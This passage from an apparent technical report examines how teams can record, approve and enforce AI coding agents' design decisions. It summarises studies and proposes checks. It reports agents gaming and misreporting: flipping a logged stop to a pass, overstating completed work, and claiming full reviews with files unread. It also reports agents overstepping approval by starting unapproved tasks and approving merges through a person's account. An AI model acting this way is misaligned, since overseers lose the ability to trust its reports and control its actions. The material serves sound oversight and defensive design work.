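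*Lore* (Stetsenko, 2026) proposes recording decisions in the commit message, the note that accompanies each saved set of changes, on labelled lines such as "Rejected", "Reversibility" and "Not-tested". Stetsenko mainly argues that separate files go out of date as the code changes, whereas a commit message stays attached to the exact change it describes. But a commit message is a poor place for a decision that is waiting for approval, because nobody can update it when the product manager approves the decision. Stetsenko proposes testing the idea by comparing two teams over six months but hasn't run the comparison.

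GitLab's *Decision log* (2026) describes a list on the work item, the page where a team discusses and tracks a feature. Each entry has a description, an author, a date and a status of "pending" or "decided". Agents can read the list and add to it. Assigning a pending entry to someone adds it to their to-do list. A person can also close a comment thread by choosing "Make a decision", which copies the result into the log. A product manager who never opens a pull request would see these entries. But the design has no fields for alternatives, reasons or code, and in April 2026 GitLab still labelled it "Still defining".

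*A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) studies a workflow for Claude Code that begins with a decision record, ends with an execution log, and requires a person's approval between stages.

| Proposal | Where the record appears | How it shows approval | What it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Decision Records | A file beside the code | It doesn't | A commit, if the team installs an optional hook |
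| Lore | The commit message | It doesn't | Nothing |
| GitLab's decision log | The work item | "Decided", with an author and a date | Nothing in the published design |
| Abdo and Brom's workflow | Files for each stage, and a log | A status that changes after the user approves in words | The next stage of work |
| AssumptionMiner | A panel beside the code | The developer confirms or edits the record | Nothing |

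None of these blocks a merge until a person has accepted the agent's decisions. The hook for Agent Decision Records comes closest, but it requires only that a record be created, not that anyone approve its contents. Anyone who can run git, including the agent, can also skip a local hook with a single option. The Decision Bank, the editable list in Kasibatla and colleagues' tool Aporia, is for a developer who is still working out what to build.

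A team could add the missing block itself. Code-hosting services can block a merge until an automated check passes, and the team could set that check to fail while any record that needs approval is still marked "proposed". The file would stay in the repository for the reviewer, and a pending entry on the work item would alert the product manager to it.

The check would also have to confirm that a person changed the status. Abdo and Brom cite a study of a fintech startup that had begun to require a review by someone other than the author. Of the next 263 merges, 71 had no approval except one that an agent had submitted through the tech lead's account. An "Accepted by" line that the agent can type is weak evidence that a person accepted the decision, so the name should come from an account that the agent can't use.

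### What happened to the logs in one workflow

Abdo and Brom give one of the few accounts of what agents write in such records over weeks of real work. In their workflow, the agent first interviews the user, one question per message, and records a decision with its discarded alternatives, its consequences and an event that should prompt a review. It then writes a specification, a plan and a task list, each of which needs approval. During the work, a main agent assigns tasks to other agents and logs every departure from the plan. After each block of tasks, it compares the project's files with an earlier inventory and is supposed to stop if it finds a change that wasn't declared in any task.

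The study covers nine features in seven projects from September and October 2026. Five of the nine were books or research documents, not software. The logs contain 154 departures from the plan.

The written stages revealed some unspecified decisions. A separate reviewing agent checked each document against a fixed list of defects and reported 75 findings serious enough to block the work. Six were for a new decision introduced in a specification, and five were for a decision left to the agent carrying out a task. A person could then settle these points before the work began, although nobody verified the reviewer's findings.

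The main agent was less reliable when it had to apply the rules to itself. It found undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work in only four of those cases. Most of the changes were harmless, and six of the 11 cases came from a program that synchronised files with cloud storage. In another case, the agent logged a stop and, seconds later, ran a script to change the verdict to a pass. The original entry survived only because the script edited the wrong row.

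In another incident, the agent asked whether to keep a chapter's figures or replace them, and the authors sent an ambiguous reply about redoing some changes. The agent treated this as approval and added four tasks to the approved list. When the reviewing agent objected that nobody had approved them, the main agent edited the tasks and started them within two minutes. The authors found out afterwards and had the figures restored. If the product manager answered the export agent's question with "yes, sort out the closed accounts", the agent could just as easily record that as approval for a link that works without a login.

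A correct entry can also go unread. In one round of work, an agent noted in four tasks that a chapter never referred to two of its figures. The main agent copied the note into the log each time, and nothing happened until the authors read the chapter themselves.

Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and ran every case, and Claude Code did much of the analysis, so the counts can't predict how often another team's logs would fail. The incidents still show why the agent shouldn't be able to edit the log used to judge its work. Abdo and Brom suggest having ordinary software run the checks and enforce the stops, though they haven't tested this.

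### How far to trust the agent's account

Evidence from other settings suggests that agents' reports of their own work are often wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real sessions with the record of what each agent had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports.

They also sorted 339 claims from cases where an agent backed down after a user challenged its report. Most (69%) overstated what the work had achieved. Another 12% were faulty technical explanations, the type of claim most similar to the reasons in a decision record. In one session, an early assessment was that an audio component might not be passing sound along. In its final report, the agent stated that the component "doesn't carry audio data", although no test had isolated it as the cause. If such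 a claim went into a decision record, later developers might avoid a component that works.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, by asking them to review sets of files and report how they had done it. Each set fit within the models' memory, so they could have read every file. The agents left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. In 80% of those runs, the agent's final response either claimed a full review or did not mention the unread files. An agent asked to record its decisions could similarly write that it "checked how the rest of the project handles downloads" without having done so.

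Agents' admissions of failure seem more reliable than their claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026), which tests agents on building and improving other agents, found nine final reports that the record contradicted, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. The record contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted failure or partial completion. The numbers are small, but they suggest giving more weight to an entry under "Not tested" than to one under "Tested".

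All three studies concern claims about completed work. No study seems to have tested whether the reasons that agents record for design choices are the real ones. Smyth and colleagues cite earlier research in which models' explanations of their answers left out what had influenced them, which is a reason for suspicion. Suppose the agent records that it used an open link for the export because the project's invoices already use one. A researcher could test that reason directly by removing the invoice link, running the agent many times, and checking whether it still chooses an open link. If it does so just as often, the recorded reason made no difference.

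Until someone runs such a test, it makes sense to rely on the parts of a record that a person can check without trusting the agent.

| Entry | How to check it |
|---|---|
| What the specification omits | Read the specification |
| Code governed | Open the functions and see whether they do what the decision requires |
| Alternatives | Ask whether they would work, whether or not the agent ever considered them |
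| Tested | Look at the output of the test run |
| Accepted by | Look at which account approved it, and whether the agent can use that account |
| Reason | No check is available if the agent supplied it |

Software can do part of this work if the team keeps the agent's transcripts. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the preceding commands and their results. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% without the detector's instructions. Neither version can check the reason an agent gives for a decision, because a transcript doesn't show what caused the agent to choose one design over another.

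### Who writes the reason

Several participants in the focus group that van Heesch and colleagues ran at the software conference already used AI to draft ADRs. The group treated this as one of the most ordinary and least controversial uses of AI, but wanted people to supply the judgement behind each decision. They also agreed that people should make the architectural decisions, write the rules that agents follow, and answer for the result. As one participant said, "It should never be 'the AI did it'".

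This is informed opinion from a session of only 90 minutes, and not all the participants were practising architects. Of the 18 who returned a questionnaire, 12 held academic posts, and the median experience in architecture was five years. But their division fits the evidence on self-reports, because it assigns a person the one entry that nobody could otherwise check.

Participants also used the records as a memory for agents that start each session knowing nothing about the last one. This makes an error in the status field more serious. *Coding agents love decision records*, a practitioner's blog post, warns that an agent may follow a recorded decision more rigidly than a person would. It also points out that an agent's stored memory doesn't show whether the team ever accepted its contents.

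Agents that draft records can get the status of a decision wrong without inventing anything. *GADR* (2026) describes an agent that writes ADRs from meeting transcripts. Senior developers listed 23 decisions in five transcripts, and the agent's 17 records covered about 18 of them, which is a useful first draft. But the agent sometimes recorded a tentative discussion as an accepted decision. If the product manager had said that departing customers could "maybe have an open link for a day", the same mistake would have marked that option as accepted, although the product manager later rejected it.

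For the export, the agent can fill in most of the record and leave its status as "proposed". The product manager then writes the reason and changes the status. Even "the agent suggested this and I had no strong view" is a useful reason, because a developer who wants to change the decision next year will know that nobody is likely to object.

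## Checking code against recorded decisions

Suppose another agent later tidies up `close_account` and removes the delay that lets departing customers collect their export. Record 14 explains why the delay exists, but that won't prevent the change unless someone checks the new code against the record. Reviewers easily miss such conflicts, so a program should do as much of the checking as possible.

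### How a decision pin works

Mitsui's decision pin turns a recorded decision into a test. For the request to compute a sphere's volume from its radius, with a function called `volume_sphere(r)`, the steps are as follows:

1. A model lists the questions that the request leaves open. One is what to do with a negative radius.
2. The model writes two throwaway programs that differ only in how they answer that question. One raises an error for a negative radius, and the other uses the value as given. The model also proposes an input that should separate them.
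3. The computer runs both programs on that input. With `volume_sphere(3.5)`, both return the same volume, so the input is no use and the model has to try again. With `volume_sphere(-2)`, one program raises an error and the other returns a negative volume, so the input is worth keeping.
4. A person looks at the two results and picks one, in this case the error.
5. The question, the input and the chosen result together form the pin, which goes into a store.
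6. An agent that writes the real function receives the pin as an instruction. Afterwards, a test runs `volume_sphere(-2)` on the agent's code and expects an error.

The third step distinguishes a pin from an ordinary example, which people usually choose because it looks typical. A pin is also written before the real code, so its expected result can't come from the code it checks, as it did in the agent's test for the empty list of messages.

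The test needs a rule for when two results count as the same. Mitsui treats all errors as the same, because the person decided whether to raise an error, not which one. For the export, the rule should ignore the timestamps inside a ZIP file, which can differ between two otherwise identical archives.

Suppose the product manager has decided that, during an outage at the support provider, customers should receive the rest of their data with a note about what is missing. The pin for that decision could look like this:

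```python
def test_pin_support_outage():
    support_api.fetch = always_fails
    export = run_export(customer_id=8841)
    assert export.files == {"profile.json", "orders.json"}
    assert "We could not include your support messages" in export.email
```

This test fails if the code cancels the export or adds an empty messages file. The last line checks the text of the email because that is what the customer sees. The drawback is that anyone who rewords the sentence it checks also has to update the test.

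### How well pins worked

Mitsui tested pins with two models on the 40 small Python tasks that had also shown how often generated tests miss a decision.

| Result | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks where the model found an input that separated the two reference programs | 37 of 40 | 37 of 40 |
| Tasks where the pin isolated the intended decision | 34 of 40 (85%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
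| Independently generated programs that the pin and the benchmark classified alike | 336 of 350 (96%) | 343 of 353 (97%) |
| New programs that gave the chosen result on the pinned input | 100 of 100 | 110 of 110 |

Writing and running the two throwaway programs added six tasks to the 37 for one model, but only one task for the other.

For the third row, the models wrote programs without any instruction about the decision. The benchmark then used its own input to determine which option each program had implemented, and the pin used a different input. The 24 disagreements came from three tasks, and the pin was wrong on two of them. In one, the pin's input distinguished the reference programs only because one had an unrelated bug, so the pin rejected ten correct programs. In the other, four programs crashed because they had no code for negative numbers, and the pin accepted the crashes as the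 deliberate error that somebody had chosen.

The person who picks a result should therefore check all of it, not only the part that answers the question. If a throwaway version of the export also left out cancelled orders by mistake, a pin that stored that version's entire archive would reject correct code that includes them.

The perfect score in the last row is limited evidence, because each model had already seen the input and answer that Mitsui would use to grade it. A fairer test used a second input that the pin didn't mention, on nine tasks for one model and ten for the other. The programs followed the pin on all 19, a general prose rule on 18, and a prose rule that stated exactly which cases it covered on all 19. As an instruction, the pin did no better than the precise prose rule, but the team can also run the pin as a test.

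Mitsui gave each model the relevant pin directly. In a real project, someone or something would first have to recognise that a new request raises a question that has already been decided, and the experiment didn't test that step.

### When the model decides how far a rule extends

Whenever a program broke a prose rule in these experiments, the model had decided for itself which cases the rule covered. The broken rule required an error for invalid input, including negative values, out-of-range values and "type violations". One task compares a list of colours with a list of patterns. In three of five attempts, a model decided that lists of different lengths were valid and returned "false" instead of raising an error.

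A model can also extend a rule too far. The formula for the *n*th octagonal number is *n*(3*n* − 2), and one recorded decision was to keep whatever type of number the caller supplied, so that `octagonal_number(3.5)` returns 29.75. Both models followed this rule when it was the only one they had. When they had twelve rules, both wrote code that treated decimals as type violations and rejected 3.5.

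Mitsui found the cause by removing one rule at a time. Without the rule about invalid input, the function returned 29.75 again, and removing any of the other ten made no difference. Neither of the conflicting rules mentions the other. Running the pinned input revealed the conflict immediately, but neither model found it in five attempts when Mitsui gave them the text of the rules and asked which ones conflicted with the rule about number types.

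That is a single pair of rules, so it can't show how common such conflicts are. Mitsui planned to test whether rerunning every pin after each new decision would catch conflicts, but couldn't produce enough of them. Even rules written to contradict the recorded decisions changed the result in only 3 of 51 combinations of task and model in one design and none of 19 in another. The tasks shared no code, so nobody knows what happens when hundreds of decisions accumulate in one product. A team still loses little by rerunning its pins, since they are ordinary tests.

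The team's standing rule on access leaves similar room for interpretation. It requires every page that returns a customer's data to make "that customer" sign in. An agent that read this literally would lock support staff out of the page where they look up orders. Another agent might decide that a delivery-tracking page doesn't really show customer data, and leave it open to anyone. The rule should name both cases:

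> This rule covers every page meant for customers, including delivery tracking. Pages for staff require a staff login instead.

### Checks for retention, dependencies and speed

In Mitsui's experiments, a pin could observe what a function returned, whether it raised an error, or how it changed its input. None of these reveals whether a file will still be in storage next month, which package built the archive, or how the export copes with a huge account. Those decisions need other kinds of test:

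```python
# Retention: a configuration test
def test_export_files_expire():
    rule = production_storage.deletion_rule("exports/")
    assert rule.enabled and rule.days == 7

# Dependencies: a manifest rule
def test_no_unapproved_packages():
    assert packages_in("requirements.lock") <= APPROVED_PACKAGES

# Speed: a load test
def test_largest_account():
    customer = create_customer(orders=40_000)
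    start = time.monotonic()
    run_export(customer.id)
    assert time.monotonic() - start < 600
```

The configuration test has to read the production setting that makes the storage service delete old files, because a correct rule on a developer's test server doesn't affect production files. The service can still fail to delete files when the setting is correct, so once a day the team should also count the export files older than eight days and send an alert if there are any.

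The manifest rule fails if the project lists a package that nobody has approved. It reads the lock file, which also includes indirect dependencies. Unlike a hook such as YUL, it catches unwanted packages even if they are up to date.

The load test should run nightly, on a database about as large as the real one and with several other exports in progress. With the invented figures used earlier, the version that makes one database query per order takes 80 seconds and passes, as it should, because the specification allows ten minutes. A team that wants to forbid that version should record a separate decision and count the queries, which would be 40,000 for the slow version and 80 for the fast one.

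Together with the pins, these tests cover most of what the product manager has decided.

| Decision | Check | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| During an outage, customers get the rest of their data and a note | Pin: run an export while the support provider is down | A provider that replies but sends only some of the messages |
| Only the customer who requested an export can download it | Pin: another signed-in customer opens the page and gets "not found" | Someone else using the direct file link during its one minute |
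| A closing account stays open until the download or the expiry date | Pin: close an account while an export is waiting, then download it | An account that closes while the system is still building the export |
| The system deletes the file after seven days | Configuration test and daily count | Temporary files, logs and backups |
| The archive uses the ZIP support built into Python | Manifest rule | Library code that an agent copies into the project |
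| An export of 40,000 orders finishes within ten minutes | Load test | Accounts that grow beyond 40,000 orders |

#### Generating checks from written rules

A team with dozens of rules may not want to write every check by hand. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) describes a tool that generates checks from a file such as `AGENTS.md`. The tool checks rules about commands by intercepting each command before it runs, rules about code style by searching the structure of the code, and rules about which modules may use which by examining the imports. Some rules require judgement, such as one in Microsoft's VS Code project that forbids changing a component through its stored settings. A model reviews changes against these rules, and the tool only issues warnings because the model may be mistaken.

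On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues, agents complied with 88.3% of the constraints when they received feedback from these checks. They complied with 67.0% when they had only the written instructions, and 50.3% when a model gave the feedback.

Someone still has to read the generated checks. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) used a model to translate rules about imports into a form a program could check. The program reported 51 rules as broken from the start, but for 15 of them the translation didn't match the original sentence or missed an exception stated in the project.

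A model can also compare code directly with a decision record. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Architectural Decision Violations* (2026) evaluates models on 109 open-source projects. The strongest models were right more than 90% of the time. They did worse on decisions about infrastructure and on anything the code didn't show, and they had trouble distinguishing a violation from a lack of evidence. For example, a model could confirm that `download_export` requires a login. But if it found no code that deletes old exports, it couldn't determine whether the team had forgotten to delete them or had left the job to the storage service.

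### Whether access to decisions changes the code

Checks find violations after the agent has written the code. Giving the agent the recorded decisions beforehand should prevent some of those violations. In *Context-Augmented Code Generation*, Dillon and Varanasi (2026) tried to measure how many. They built a small analytics website, wrote 15 decisions for it, and gave Claude Code eight tasks. They tested the agent with only the code, and again when it could also use Brief, a product that stores a team's decisions along with information about its customers. Each decision that applied to a task was worth one to three points, for a total of 41. Averaged over three runs, the agent scored 19 points (46%) without Brief and 39 (95%) with it.

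Both authors list Brief as their affiliation. They chose the decisions and deliberately made them invisible or misleading in the code. They acknowledge that the score measures whether the agent followed the decisions that Brief supplied.

With Brief, the agent also wrote a specification with acceptance criteria first, could ask questions while it worked, and had 30 minutes per task rather than the five allowed without it. The runs without Brief lasted about 5.1 minutes on average, so the limit may have cut some of them short. Dillon and Varanasi discuss the specification and the questions as possible explanations for the gap, but not the time limit. They propose testing a specification without the records, and the records without a specification.

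They also claim in the abstract that the agent without Brief followed every decision that was visible in the code. But in their results, the agent missed two of the eight visible decisions and followed a third in only one of two tasks. Their claim that it never followed decisions that weren't visible in the code is based on only two decisions, each tested in one task.

Some of the lost points had little to do with recorded decisions. In a task about splitting a long list of users into pages, the agent without Brief found some existing code for paging, concluded that the feature was finished and changed nothing. This mistake accounted for five of the 22 points it lost.

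Two other tasks make a better case for records. One was to add a button for exporting analytics data. The team had decided that every export must go through `withAuditLog`, a function already in the project, but nothing in the code enforced this. The agent's export worked but left no audit trail. The other task was to let administrators delete many items at once and log the action. The agent used `createAuditEntry`, a similar function that doesn't produce what the company's compliance report needs. An agent can see from the code that both functions exist, but it needs a record to learn which one the team chose.

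The benchmark makes it plausible that agents follow more decisions when they can read them, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. A team can try this without buying anything by instructing its agent to read the decision records in the repository. The experiment didn't compare Brief with such an instruction, so it doesn't show whether Brief works better.

### When the record and the code disagree

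Some recorded rules don't match the code even when they are new. Ghimire and Damian checked two kinds of statement against the code in 3,602 instruction files for agents, from 3,346 open-source projects. Only about 2.2% of 41,090 references to files and folders were wrong, a rate similar to that in README files written for people. But 33 of 184 rules about imports (18%) were already broken when they were written, mostly by older code, and nearly all of those 33 stayed broken.

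One project's file forbids importing `encoding/json` in business code, but that code already imported it 107 times. Several of the broken rules concern a library that the team is trying to stop using, so they are goals, though usually not labelled as such. An agent then reads the rule along with dozens of examples that contradict it.

A rule that old code breaks may still be useful for new code. Ghimire and Damian followed 7,480 later commits to code that the rules covered and confirmed only 14 that added a violation, although they can't show that the rules were the reason for the low number.

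If the company's invoice emails already contain links that anyone can open, they break the access rule from its first day, and an agent looking for an example may copy them. The rule should state the exception: "Invoice links do not follow this rule yet. Do not copy them." The automated check can list the invoice links as a known exception and fail if a new open link appears.

#### What agents do with outdated instructions

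Other instructions are correct at first and become wrong when the code or the decision changes. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small projects in which the instruction file specified one convention, such as `print`, and all the existing code used another, such as a logging library. Claude Code and Codex each added a feature to every project twice, and 90.1% of their choices followed the outdated file.

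Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. Codex rarely mentioned it. Codex rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

Xu and Wu reversed this by adding one sentence to the user's settings, which told the agents to follow the existing code when it disagreed with the documentation and to report every disagreement. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices and reported conflicts in every run. But the documentation was outdated in all 40 projects, whereas when code conflicts with a decision record, the code may be wrong. An agent following this sentence could see the invoice links, conclude that the access rule was out of date, and put an open link in the export email. The instruction to report disagreements is worth adopting, but the instruction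 to follow the code is risky for consequential decisions.

The practitioner's post *Coding agents love decision records* gives a safer instruction, which is that agents should treat accepted records as binding, proposed ones as background and superseded ones as history. If a task conflicts with an accepted record, the agent should stop, discuss whether to change the task or the record, and propose a change. The instruction came from a case in which a record still required an old way of handling storage. An agent building a new feature kept the old design and added another layer to make the feature fit, without mentioning the mismatch.

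Agents rarely fix the text that misled them. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) gave two Claude models bugs to fix in three real projects, each with one outdated line in its instructions. In the 133 runs where an agent followed the outdated line, it nearly always worked around the problem and fixed the bug. It mentioned the mismatch in its final report in 21 of those runs, and never corrected the file or suggested doing so. The agents were not told to maintain documentation, but that is true of most programming tasks.

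One of the outdated lines was a test command for a folder that had moved. The command ran no tests, but the computer reported success because the agents had passed the command's output through another program. In 19 of 40 runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 first checked its repair with a command that tested nothing. The checks for the export could also report success without running any tests if somebody moved the pins to a new folder. The build should therefore count the pins it runs and fail if it runs fewer than the team has recorded.

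### Who retires a record, and when

The person who accepted a decision, or whoever has since taken over that responsibility, should be the one to retire it. An agent may propose retiring it. A developer can correct a file path or function name in the record without asking, because the decision stays the same.

| What happens | Who acts | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The company changes how long it keeps export files | Product manager | Accept a new record that supersedes record 14 |
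| A developer renames `close_account` | Developer | Correct the name in the record |
| A pin fails after a change to the code | Developer | Repair the code, or ask the product manager if the new behaviour is intentional |
| An agent finds that a task conflicts with the record | Product manager | Change either the task or the record before the agent continues |
| The company discontinues the export | Product manager | Mark the record as withdrawn and remove its checks |

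The best time to update the instructions is in the same commit as the code. The projects that Ghimire and Damian studied eventually fixed 61% of the file paths in their instructions that code changes had made wrong, most of them in the same commit as the change. The remaining errors had been there for a median of 59 days when the study ended.

A program can remind people to do this. *Codified Context* (2026) describes one large project in which outdated documents misled agents at least twice. The paper includes a script that runs at the start of each session and warns the agent if code has changed without an update to the matching specification. A similar script for the export could use the "Code governed" field of each record.

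Replacing an outdated instruction works better than deleting it. In one of the projects Mehtiyev and colleagues used, agents still guessed the old folder in 20 of 80 runs after the researchers removed the instruction, but never did so when the instruction gave the new location. If the company shortens the retention period to three days, the team should therefore put the new period in the specification and link the old record to its replacement. The configuration test has to change in the same commit, or it will still check for seven days.

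An agent can also make a failing pin pass by editing its expected result. To prevent this, the team can keep the pins in a separate folder and set the code-hosting service to require the product manager's approval for any change there.
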